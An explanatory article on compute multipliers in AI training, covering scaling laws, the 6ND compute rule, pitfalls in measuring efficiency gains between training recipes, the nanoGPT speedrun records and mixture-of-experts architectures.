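# Compute multipliers: how better architectures and training methods substitute for computing power in AI

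## What a compute multiplier is

A compute multiplier is the computation that an older way of training an AI model needs to reach some level of performance, divided by the computation that a newer way needs to reach the same level. If a better architecture or training method cuts the computation needed for the same performance from 10 units to 5, the multiplier is 2. A model can improve because its developer used more computation or got more out of each unit, and these are hard to tell apart from outside. Researchers want a multiplier because it puts both on one scale, expressing the efficiency gain as an equivalent increase in computation.

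### Tokens, parameters and loss

Most work on compute multipliers concerns language models, which read and write text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The dataset used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

The model is a large collection of adjustable numbers, its parameters, arranged in layers. Nearly all current language models use the transformer architecture, in which a step called attention lets each token use information from the tokens before it. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training runs real text through the model and adjusts the parameters so that the actual next token gets a higher probability.

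Loss is the average error of these predictions on text the model has not seen. For one token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. This is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half, and 3.0 for one in twenty. Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. An average loss of 1.94 nats means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens, since e^1.94 ≈ 7. This number, seven, is the model's perplexity, so some papers call the loss log-perplexity.

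Developers train models in stages, as described in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In pretraining, the model trains on an enormous quantity of general data for weeks or months, which produces a base model. Post-training then refines the base model through fine-tuning on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Next-token loss is a natural measure for pretraining. It suits post-training less well because the aim there is useful answers, so researchers usually compare benchmark scores instead.

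### Counting the operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point addition or multiplication. (FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a chip.) For a dense transformer, meaning one in which every token passes through every parameter, a simple rule gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues explain the 6 by counting the operations per parameter for each token. In the "forward pass", when a token passes through the model, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training adds a "backward pass", which computes how each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about 4 FLOP per parameter, because each layer needs one calculation to correct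 its own parameters and another to pass the error back to the layer before it. The two passes together take about 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute was about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. They also counted the operations in full for six smaller models and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times what this formula gives.

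The rule ignores the computation that attention uses to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the context length (the amount of text the model handles at once). By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the ratio of this computation to the rest is the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (the number of values that stand for one token inside the model). For 1,024 tokens and a width of 1,600, that is 5%. For 131,072 tokens and a width of 8,192, it is more than 100%, so 6ND is far too low. For a mixture of experts, an architecture that sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, N should count only the parameters that one token uses.

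### The scaling law

Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, and a scaling law is a fitted formula for that fall. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no model could remove, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

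For Chinchilla, the formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94 nats. The reducible loss, which more compute or better methods can still remove, is about 0.25 nats. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, used roughly the same compute, but its predicted loss is higher, at 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99 nats. It had too many parameters and too little training data for its compute budget. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimate that correcting this imbalance cuts the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 2 to 4, depending on the size of the model.

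Practitioners remember the corrected split as "20 tokens per parameter", and it has held up fairly well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) compared three versions of the original models' parameter counts, which differed by up to 15.2%, and found that neither the fitted law nor the ratio changed meaningfully.

If a developer always picks the best N and D for the budget, the formula collapses to one in compute alone:

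L = E + k × C^(−c)

The reason is that the best N grows as C to the power β/(α+β), so the parameter and data penalties both shrink as C to the power −αβ/(α+β). The new exponent c is therefore αβ/(α+β), which is 0.15 on the fitted values. The constant k sets the size of the reducible loss and is about 1,070 when C is in FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier found a much smaller exponent, 0.050, but their formula had no E.

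### The multiplier and effective compute

A training recipe is everything that turns compute and data into a model: the architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters), the schedule, the number format and the remaining settings. Any compute multiplier needs a reference recipe, the older one against which the comparison runs. Call the multiplier m. The new recipe with compute C then reaches the loss that the reference recipe would reach with m × C, and this product is the effective compute of the run. Putting it into the short formula gives

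L = E + k × (m × C)^(−c) = E + m^(−c) × k × C^(−c)

so the new recipe shrinks the reducible loss by the factor m^(−c).

If c = 0.05, a 3x multiplier lowers reducible loss to 3^(−0.05) = 0.947 of its previous value, a fall of about 5%. A 10x multiplier lowers it to 0.891, a fall of about 11%. Training the old recipe with 3 or 10 times as much compute would reduce the loss by the same amounts.

With c = 0.15, the same two multipliers cut reducible loss by about 15% and 30%. These percentages are larger, but they apply to a smaller quantity. Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no E, so their 11% is 11% of the whole loss. On Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, a 30% cut in reducible loss at Chinchilla's budget removes about 0.07 nats out of 1.93, or just under 4% of the whole loss. A percentage fall in loss therefore means little unless the reader knows what the author subtracted first. The multiplier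 avoids this problem in principle because it is a ratio of two amounts of compute at equal loss.

The algebra holds only if m is constant. If a recipe changes the exponent c, its multiplier grows or shrinks with compute, so a multiplier measured in small runs may not hold for large ones.

Effective compute is useful mainly for combining growth in computing power and gains in efficiency into one number. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows 5x a year. If recipes also became 3x more efficient over the same year (an invented figure), effective compute would grow 15x. Ho and colleagues divide the efficiency gains into those from using parameters better and those from using data better. Because compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (N × D), a 1.5x gain on parameters and a 2x gain on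 data combine to 3x. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

### Where the measure comes from

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made the first well-known measurement of this kind, on image recognition. They used the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks, as their target. On the ImageNet test, the right label is among AlexNet's top five guesses 79.1% of the time. They trained a series of later architectures, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each one needed to match that accuracy. By 2019 the best of them, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it used 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half the operations per pass. GoogLeNet,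 from 2014, already needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet. Each of its passes took more than twice as many operations, but it needed 11 times fewer passes.

The 44x figure is sensitive to when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and Hernandez and Brown note that the measured gain would have been 30x if training had ended there. The method also leaves out the advance AlexNet itself made, because no earlier system reached its accuracy and could serve as a comparison. For this reason, Hernandez and Brown think their approach understates progress overall.

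They also made an early estimate of growth in effective compute. The largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and efficiency at AlexNet's level had improved 25-fold, which multiply to a 7.5-million-fold increase. They rightly flag this as the more speculative part of the paper, since the 25-fold figure comes from one image task, while the largest runs of 2018 included systems for playing Go. OpenAI, where both worked, compared effective compute to adjusting dollars for inflation, because a fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012.

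Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, called the ratio the compute-equivalent gain and proposed a way to estimate it for post-training techniques. Researchers measure the performance of a model trained with compute C before and after adding the improvement, then estimate the training compute C′ that the model would have needed to reach the new score without it. The gain is C′/C. For example, Toolformer, a model of 6.7 billion parameters with access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was above 20.

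Their results also show how much the measured gain depends on the test. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned on human examples and preferences, they report a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions but none on many standard language benchmarks. Average loss over varied text is a broader measure than any one benchmark, which is one reason to prefer it for comparing pretraining recipes.

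"Compute multiplier" is the AI laboratories' own term. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, brought it to a wide audience in January 2025 with *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, where he wrote that every frontier company regularly finds such multipliers, often of about 1.2x, sometimes of 2x and once in a while of 10x. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the developer Magic claims a multiplier of more than 10x for its whole recipe, compared with leading open-weight base models.

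### Savings that are easy to confuse with it

Amodei's usage is wider than the definition above. He counts new generations of hardware, and ways of running a model more efficiently on existing hardware, as shifts of the same curve. For a company's budget that makes sense. For judging a recipe it does not, and the bill for a training run shows why:

cost = C ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation) × price of chip time

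Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Suppose Chinchilla's training run of 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP used chips that have a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and cost $2 an hour each, at 40% utilisation. The price and speed are round numbers for illustration.

| Change | Operations (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 × 10^23 | 408,000 | $817,000 |
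| Recipe with a 2x compute multiplier | 2.9 × 10^23 | 204,000 | $408,000 |
| Chips twice as fast at the same hourly price | 5.9 × 10^23 | 204,000 | $408,000 |
| Utilisation up from 40% to 50% | 5.9 × 10^23 | 327,000 | $653,000 |
| All three | 2.9 × 10^23 | 82,000 | $163,000 |

Together, the three changes cut the bill by a factor of 5, but the compute multiplier is still 2 because only the new recipe reduced the number of operations. Reducing the number of operations improves algorithmic efficiency, while faster or cheaper chips improve hardware efficiency.

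Better utilisation counts as systems efficiency. One source is parallelism, which divides a run among many chips so that few of them sit idle. FlashAttention is also a systems efficiency gain, though Ho and colleagues list it among algorithmic improvements. It computes the same attention result while moving less data to and from the chip's memory, so the run finishes sooner but 6ND does not change.

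Real cost figures mix all of these. Hernandez and Brown found that matching the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger image classifier, took 10 times less compute in 2019 than in 2015. In a public contest on the same target, the cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in under a year. The two factors cover different periods, so they can't be compared directly, but cheaper cloud computing and better use of the chips clearly accounted for much of the fall in cost. The factor of 10 is also uncertain, because OpenAI's summary of the study lists 17 and 0.75 teraflop/s-days for the 2015 and 2019 models, a ratio of 23.

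A multiplier measured on one training run also doesn't apply to all the compute used to develop a model. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that companies also use compute to run experiments, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. A long search for a new recipe may use more compute than the recipe saves in its first training run.

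The compute needed to run a finished model is separate from the compute needed to train it. Producing a token takes only the forward pass, about 2 FLOP per parameter, so Chinchilla needs a quarter of the operations per token that Gopher does, although the two took about the same compute to train. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) calculates how many requests a model must serve before it saves compute overall to train a smaller model on more tokens than the 20-to-1 ratio recommends. Such a model has a compute multiplier below 1 against a reference run that follows the ratio, but it may still use less compute over training and use combined.

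## Measuring the multiplier between two training recipes

Researchers can choose how much compute a training run uses, but they learn its loss only at the end. To compare two recipes at equal loss, they train each one at several budgets, draw a curve of loss against compute for each, and read the multiplier off the curves. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the training data and the held-out text, so that both recipes see the same tokens.
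2. Tune both recipes with equal care.
3. Train each recipe at several sizes, with the best split between parameters and tokens at each budget.
4. Let every run finish its learning-rate decay, the gradual reduction of the optimiser's step size to zero or close to it.
5. Fit a scaling law to the final losses of each recipe.
6. Pick a loss that both curves cover, and divide the baseline's compute at that loss by the new recipe's.

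The last step is to measure the horizontal distance between the curves on a plot with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis. If that distance changes along the curves, the multiplier depends on scale, and any single figure needs to be reported with the compute at which it holds. The chosen loss also needs to lie within the range of the runs, because outside that range the result depends heavily on the fitted value of E, the irreducible loss.

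Estimates from published figures usually skip most of these steps. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) estimate a multiplier of about 11x for DeepSeek-V3 over Llama 3.1 405B by comparing 2.788 million GPU-hours with 30.84 million. As the researchers acknowledge, the two models differ in chips, training data and much else, so the ratio compares two whole projects. When they trained small models with and without particular techniques, the combined gain was at most 3.5x.

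### A worked example

Suppose a baseline recipe follows this curve, with C in FLOP and all numbers invented:

L = 1.70 + 0.70 × (C / (3 × 10^21))^(−0.05)

Suppose a baseline recipe reaches a loss of 2.40 at 3 × 10^21 FLOP. A new recipe reaches the same loss at 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so its multiplier seems to be 2x. Then someone retunes the baseline's learning rate, and the baseline needs only 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. The multiplier is now 1.8/1.5 = 1.2x.

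| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, baseline as first tuned | Loss, baseline retuned | Loss, new recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^19 | 2.581 | 2.559 | 2.551 |
| 3 × 10^20 | 2.485 | 2.466 | 2.459 |
| 3 × 10^21 | 2.400 | 2.382 | 2.376 |
| **Compute needed for a loss of 2.40** | 3.0 × 10^21 | 1.8 × 10^21 | 1.5 × 10^21 |

Of the original 2x, the learning rate accounts for 3/1.8 = 1.67x and the new recipe for 1.2x. The 1.67x is a real reduction in compute, but anyone using the old recipe could have achieved it by tuning the learning rate in some trial runs. At the largest budget, the apparent 2x corresponded to a loss gap of only 0.024 nats, and the remaining 1.2x corresponds to a gap of 0.006 nats.

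### Undertuned baselines

Several papers that proposed a new optimiser compared it with the same baseline, a model of about 100 million parameters trained with settings taken from GPT-3. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the learning rate alone made training this baseline up to 2x faster. Some of the earlier papers had claimed a 2x speedup for their new optimiser.

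Wen and colleagues then compared AdamW, long the standard optimiser for language models, with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned every optimiser separately. Giving two optimisers the same settings would have been unfair because the best values can differ widely. Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, worked best at about 0.6 for the optimiser Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. The researchers varied one setting at a time and kept a new value if it lowered the final loss by more than 0.003, cycling through the settings until no change met that threshold. They did this for six combinations of model size and data, retuned only the sensitive settings for another six, and extrapolated those settings to the 1.2-billion-parameter model.

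To turn losses into speed-ups, they fitted a curve for AdamW at each model size:

L(D) = α × D^(−B) + β

D is the number of training tokens, and α, B and β are fitted separately for each model size. If another optimiser reaches some loss with D₁ tokens, the curve gives the D₂ tokens that AdamW would need for the same loss, and the speed-up is D₂/D₁. Both models have the same number of parameters, so under the 6ND rule this is also the ratio of compute.

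No optimiser's speed-up over AdamW exceeded about 1.4x, although the published claims had mostly been 2x and one was 3x. The claim closest to the measured value was 1.4x for the optimiser Soap, whose developers had tuned their baseline separately. The gains shrank as models grew, from 1.4x at 130 million parameters to roughly 1.3x at the next sizes and 1.1x at 1.2 billion. At a given model size, however, the best optimisers gained more over AdamW when the model trained on more tokens. A quoted speed-up is therefore hard to use without the model size and the number of training tokens.

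Wen and colleagues also fitted curves to 16 runs and predicted that Muon, one of the fastest optimisers in their tests, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. That prediction extrapolates a very small gap across a sixfold increase in model size, so it deserves less weight than the measurements. The developers of Kimi K2, a far larger model, used a variant of Muon to train it.

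Tuning the baseline does not always make the comparison fair. The developers of Sophia, another optimiser with a claimed 2x speed-up, tuned AdamW's learning rate. But their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would otherwise have been. With shuffled data, Wen and colleagues found no significant speed-up from Sophia in models below 500 million parameters.

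Careful studies can still disagree about which optimiser is best. Semenov and colleagues ran a similar benchmark at about the same time and found that two other optimisers, Mars and AdEMaMix, outperformed Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this largely to batch size, the number of tokens the model processes between updates. Semenov and colleagues used batches of 20,000 or 100,000 tokens in their most heavily tuned runs, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisier updates, which favours optimisers that average the noise away.

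### Choosing the units

Loss is broader than any one benchmark and can also reveal smaller gains. In Wen and colleagues' largest runs, with 1.2 billion parameters and 193 billion tokens, Muon had a lower loss than AdamW, but averaged 66.98 over ten benchmarks against AdamW's 67.15. A gain of 1.1x is too small for those benchmarks to detect. Researchers still need benchmarks to evaluate post-training and to check whether a lower loss leads to better answers.

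Loss per token is comparable only between models that cut text into the same tokens. A tokenizer with longer tokens leaves fewer predictions to make, and each one is harder. Bits per byte corrects for this:

bits per byte = loss per token ÷ (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

Suppose one model has a loss of 2.40 per token with tokens that average 4.0 bytes, and another has a loss of 2.80 with tokens that average 4.8 bytes. Their losses are 0.866 and 0.842 bits per byte, so the second model is better even though its loss per token is higher.

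The last choice is whether to measure compute in FLOP or chip-hours. The 6ND rule leaves out the optimiser's own arithmetic, so it misses the extra time a slow optimiser takes. *Noise-Adaptive Layerwise Learning Rates* (2025) reports that ten training steps of a 1.1-billion-parameter model took 64.55 seconds with AdamW and 69.62 with Muon, or 7.9% longer. A 1.10x saving in tokens would then be a saving of only 1.10/1.079 = 1.02x in chip-hours. A careful report gives both figures, because chip-hours show what a method saves today, while FLOP are a better guide to what it could save if engineers reduce such overheads.

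### Unfinished learning-rate decay

A high learning rate makes fast progress but keeps the parameters bouncing around good values. When the rate decays near the end of training, they settle and the loss drops. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a 2.45% drop in loss for diffusion models, which generate text differently from most language models.

In the worked example, a 2.45% drop from 2.40 is 0.059 nats, and the baseline would need 5.8 times as much compute to achieve the same drop without decay. Anyone who compares a finished run with an unfinished one could therefore wrongly find a large multiplier between two identical recipes.

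A milder form of this error affects one result in *Noise-Adaptive Layerwise Learning Rates*. Its proposed optimiser, LANTON, finished a 20-billion-token run with a loss of about 2.57. A variant of Muon reached the same loss after 30 billion tokens, which suggests a 1.5x gain. But the Muon run was scheduled for 40 billion tokens, so with a cosine decay to zero, its learning rate would still have been about 15% of its peak at 30 billion. A Muon run with a shorter schedule might have reached 2.57 in fewer than 30 billion tokens, so the true gain is probably below 1.5x.

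Comparing two unfinished runs can also mislead. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the open OLMo 2 models, describes a test of four peak learning rates on the 7-billion-parameter model: 3, 6, 9 and 12 × 10^−4. The higher rates gave lower losses early on, but the lower rates eventually overtook them. The lowest rate passed the second-lowest well after 200 billion tokens. The OLMo team then took each model at 300 billion tokens and decayed its learning rate to zero over another 50 billion. All four ended at practically the same training loss, with the lowest rate very slightly behind. The decay reduced the loss more in the runs with higher rates, by enough to close the gap.

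One online commentator has described the gap between the undecayed curves as an apparent 2x multiplier that vanished. The OLMo report contains no 2x figure, and its team was choosing a learning rate, not claiming an efficiency gain. But the gap did disappear when the team again compared the two lowest rates after training on 2 trillion tokens and then decaying the learning rate over 100 billion tokens of higher-quality data. The average scores on nine benchmark tasks were 73.8 and 73.9.

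Skipping the decay would save a lot of compute, because a single long run could then supply many points on the curve. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* argues that this shortcut is justified because the decay improved loss by a constant factor and did not change the best settings. This works if both recipes gain the same percentage from the decay, since two runs with equal loss before it then have equal loss after it, and the horizontal distance between the curves stays the same. The OLMo runs do not meet that condition, and neither do the results in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026), which compares two ways of combining images and text in one model. In that comparison, the decay did not change the conclusion but narrowed the difference in loss. Researchers who use the shortcut should at least decay a few runs of each recipe to check that the gains match.

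### How much noise matters

Two runs of the same recipe end at slightly different losses, because the random starting parameters and the order of the data differ. Loss falls so slowly with compute that these small differences matter a great deal. If R is the reducible loss, c the exponent of the scaling law and ε an error in the measured loss, the error multiplies the measured gain by

(R / (R − ε))^(1/c) ≈ e^(ε/(c × R))

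With R = 0.7, c = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this is (0.70/0.69)^20 = 1.33. An error of less than half a percent in the loss therefore raises the measured multiplier by a third. An equal error in the other direction lowers it by a quarter, so a recipe with a true multiplier of 1.2x could be measured at anywhere from 0.9x to 1.6x.

The product c × R is the steepness of the curve, and it falls as models improve. On Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, an error of 0.01 in loss shifts the multiplier by about 4% at 10^18 FLOP but by about 30% at Chinchilla's budget. Small experiments therefore measure multipliers much more precisely than large ones, even though developers care about the large ones.

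Where budgets allow, repeating runs makes the comparison more precise. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between one run of each recipe has a standard deviation of 0.014. Eight runs of each reduce this to 0.005, which in the example still leaves an uncertainty of about 15% in the multiplier. Developers don't train a frontier model eight times to compare recipes. Fitting a curve through runs at many sizes takes less compute and also reduces the noise, because the errors of individual runs partly cancel.

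Imperfect tuning adds an error of the same kind. When tuning, Wen and colleagues ignored improvements below 0.003 nats, which is worth about 4% of the tokens in their largest runs by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. The 1.1x measured by Wen and colleagues exceeds this tolerance, but not by much.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The best public record of such gains comes from the modded-nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The target comes from Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), which reached that loss in 45 minutes.

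According to the contest's documentation from early 2025, a copy of which is kept by Ecosyste.ms, entrants may change almost anything except the stream of training and validation tokens. They must also submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of p < 0.01, that their average loss is no higher than 3.28. A similar contest has a stricter rule. According to *record submissions*, its entrants must beat the best score by at least 0.005 nats at the same significance level.

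The ban on changing the tokens excluded one fast run. In January 2025, an entrant finished in 2.77 minutes, faster than the record at the time, by using a tokenizer with a vocabulary nearly half the size. The new tokenizer still averaged as many bytes per token, so the smaller vocabulary saved parameters and operations without increasing the number of tokens.

| Date | Time | Main change |
|---|---|---|
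| May 2024 | 45 min | Karpathy's reproduction |
| June 2024 | 31.4 min | Retuned learning rate, different encoding of token positions |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon |
| 18 October 2024 | 12.0 min | Newer version of the PyTorch software |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 min | FlexAttention, faster code for restricted attention patterns |
| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 min | Several small changes to attention and the optimiser |
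| May 2026 | 81.2 s | A learned gate on attention, which allowed 30 fewer steps |
| June 2026 | 77.34 s | Work by an automated research system |

Improvements have become very small. The May 2026 record came from a student project at Yale and beat the previous time by 0.6 seconds, or 0.7% (djdumpling 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*). The following month, Wang (2026) reported that an automated system had lowered the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. This is the latest record reported, and it is 35 times faster than the starting point.

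The contest measures time, which falls when a recipe needs fewer training tokens or makes better use of the chips. The token counts suggest that the 35x came mostly from needing fewer tokens. By early 2025, the time had fallen 15-fold and the number of training tokens had fallen 13.7-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. Since the model stayed roughly the same size, faster processing of each token accounts for only the remaining factor of 1.1. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds the same 1.1x for 2024 to 2026, using operation counts that AI models estimated from the contest's logs. The 1.1x is a net figure. Spreading Muon's work across the chips and upgrading PyTorch together cut the time from 15.2 to 12.0 minutes, a factor of 1.27, so other changes must have made each token slower to process.

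A bigger problem is that the starting recipe lagged behind good practice in 2024, so much of the measured speed-up came from catching up. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) classified the 77 records up to March 2026, which together gave a 31x speed-up. Techniques taken directly from existing papers or software contributed 6.7x, adaptations of existing work 3.0x, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6x. Most of the first 20 records applied methods already in use elsewhere.

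Muon's share of the gain is uncertain for the same reason. The best time with AdamW is still about 31 minutes, from June 2024, because nobody has had a reason to combine AdamW with the later improvements. A fork of the contest's code, *modded nanogpt remixed*, is an attempt to build that missing baseline. Muon and its first refinements cut the time from 31.4 to 22.3 minutes, a 1.4x speedup, which is at least consistent with what Wen and colleagues measured at this size. The contest also has a separate track for optimisers that counts training steps. Prime Intellect, an AI company that ran its agents on that track, reports a baseline of 3,290 steps and a human record of 2,600, a 1.27x gain.

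The evidence is mixed on whether the tricks work on larger models, which is the question that matters most outside the contest. The most direct test scaled the contest's recipe of 18 October 2024 up to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. That model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, and cost $233 to train, compared with $576 for Karpathy's reproduction, a gain of 2.5x. On the small model, the recipes of that day were 3.4 to 3.75 times faster than the baseline. The first comparison uses cost at equal benchmark score and the second uses time at equal loss, so they aren't exactly comparable, but most but not all of the gain seems to have carried over to a model twelve times larger.

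The contest's medium track, for models of about 350 million parameters, is consistent with this. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* reports similar gains on the two tracks, slightly larger for the small model. It attributes part of the difference to hacks that work only at one scale, such as particular learning-rate adjustments. Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, expects methods that impose extra structure on the network to scale badly, such as logit softcapping, which limits how extreme the model's raw scores for the next token can get. Of the contest's methods, Muon has been taken to the largest scale. METR notes that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted it for models far larger than any in the contest. Their choice is good evidence that Muon works at that scale, but it doesn't show how large the gain is.

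## Architectures that need less computation per token

The speedrun's gains came mostly from reducing D, the number of training tokens in C ≈ 6ND. The largest open models instead reduce N by using only a few percent of their parameters per token. Their developers also reduced the computation needed for attention, which the 6ND rule leaves out. Reducing the operations per token isn't enough to produce a compute multiplier, because the resulting model may also predict worse.

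### How a mixture of experts works

Each layer of a transformer combines attention with a feed-forward network, which processes each token on its own. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the steps for one token in one layer:

1. The token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, its vector. The router stores one vector per expert and takes the dot product of the token's vector with each of them. A sigmoid function turns each result into a score between 0 and 1.
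2. The router picks the K experts with the highest scores.
3. It divides each chosen score by the sum of the chosen scores, which gives weights that add up to 1.
4. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs using these weights. It also adds the output of "shared" experts, which process every token.

If a layer has four experts with scores of 0.90, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.20, and K is 2, the router picks the top two and gives them weights of 0.60 and 0.40.

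Because the router learns its scores during training, an imbalance between experts can grow. An expert that receives more tokens gets more training and may then score higher, until a few experts process nearly all the tokens and the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually added a penalty for uneven use to the loss, but a strong penalty makes the predictions worse. DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on a bias for each expert. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts by a small fixed amount and raises the bias of underloaded ones. The router adds the bias to the scores when it picks experts, but not when it weights their outputs. If the expert with a score of 0.60 had a bias of −0.10, its selection score would fall to 0.50, and the expert with 0.55 would take its place. The weights would still come from the original scores: 0.90/1.45 = 0.62 and 0.55/1.45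 = 0.38.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them, called its active parameters, for each token. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter, or 6 × (37 × 10^9) = 2.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would take 4.0 × 10^12 FLOP per token, 18 times as many. Over DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, the total is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and would be 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the dense model.

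The compute multiplier is almost certainly below 18, because the dense model would reach a lower loss on the same tokens. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski et al., 2024) assumes this in the form of its scaling law. If DeepSeek-V3 predicted as well as a dense model with 200 billion parameters (an invented figure) trained on the same tokens, its multiplier would be 200/37 = 5.4.

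### What the scaling laws found

A developer who builds a mixture of experts has to decide how finely to divide it and how many experts to leave idle. Krajewski and colleagues studied the fineness, which they call granularity, G. Doubling G halves the size of each expert, doubles the number of experts and doubles how many of them each token uses. Total and active parameters stay the same, but the router has more combinations to choose from. Their law, as *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) writes it out, is

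L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

where N is the number of active parameters, c is the irreducible loss, and the other letters apart from D and G are fitted constants. Finer experts shrink the coefficient on N, though never below a, and leave the exponent α alone. Such a gain has the same multiplier at every scale. If the coefficient falls by 10% and α is 0.34, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, the model does as well as one with (1/0.9)^(1/0.34) = 1.36 times as many active parameters.

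The router has to score every expert for every token, though, which also takes computation. In one setting that Krajewski and colleagues tested, a granularity of 8 gave the best result. At 16, the computation needed for routing outweighed the gain.

Sparsity is the share of experts that a token does not use. Developers can raise it by adding experts while keeping the number used per token fixed, which increases total parameters but hardly changes the operations per token. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found that as sparsity increased, the best achievable loss fell at all five compute budgets tested, and the best model had more total parameters and fewer active ones. The fitted laws predicted the loss of larger models to within 0.0037 on average, but their coefficients changed substantially with granularity, so no single formula covered all the designs. *Towards a Comprehensive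 Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, based on 446 experiments, likewise found that the best share of active parameters falls as models grow.

*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives some theoretical support for this. It derives an error bound in which using more experts per token improves the approximation but adds error from estimating their parameters with limited data and from choosing among them. The best number of experts per token depends on the total number of experts only through a logarithm, so doubling the total should hardly change it. Larger pools should therefore go with greater sparsity. This agrees with the experiments, although a bound of this kind needn't describe how real models behave.

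*Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), by the developers of the Ling models, gives the clearest multiplier against a dense baseline, which they call "efficiency leverage". It predicts a gain of more than 7x at 10^22 FLOP for a mixture of experts with 3.1% of its experts active and a granularity of 12. To check this, the Ling team trained a mixture of experts with 0.85 billion active and 17.5 billion total parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, each on 1 trillion tokens. The mixture of experts reached a slightly lower loss using about 5.1 × 10^21 FLOP, while the dense model used about 3.7 × 10^22, or 7.2 times as much.

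The dense baseline was trained on 164 tokens per parameter, far above the usual 20. But by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a dense model with the best split of compute between parameters and tokens would reach the same loss with only about 5% less compute. A more serious limit on the 7x is that the sparse model stores 2.9 times as many parameters as the dense one.

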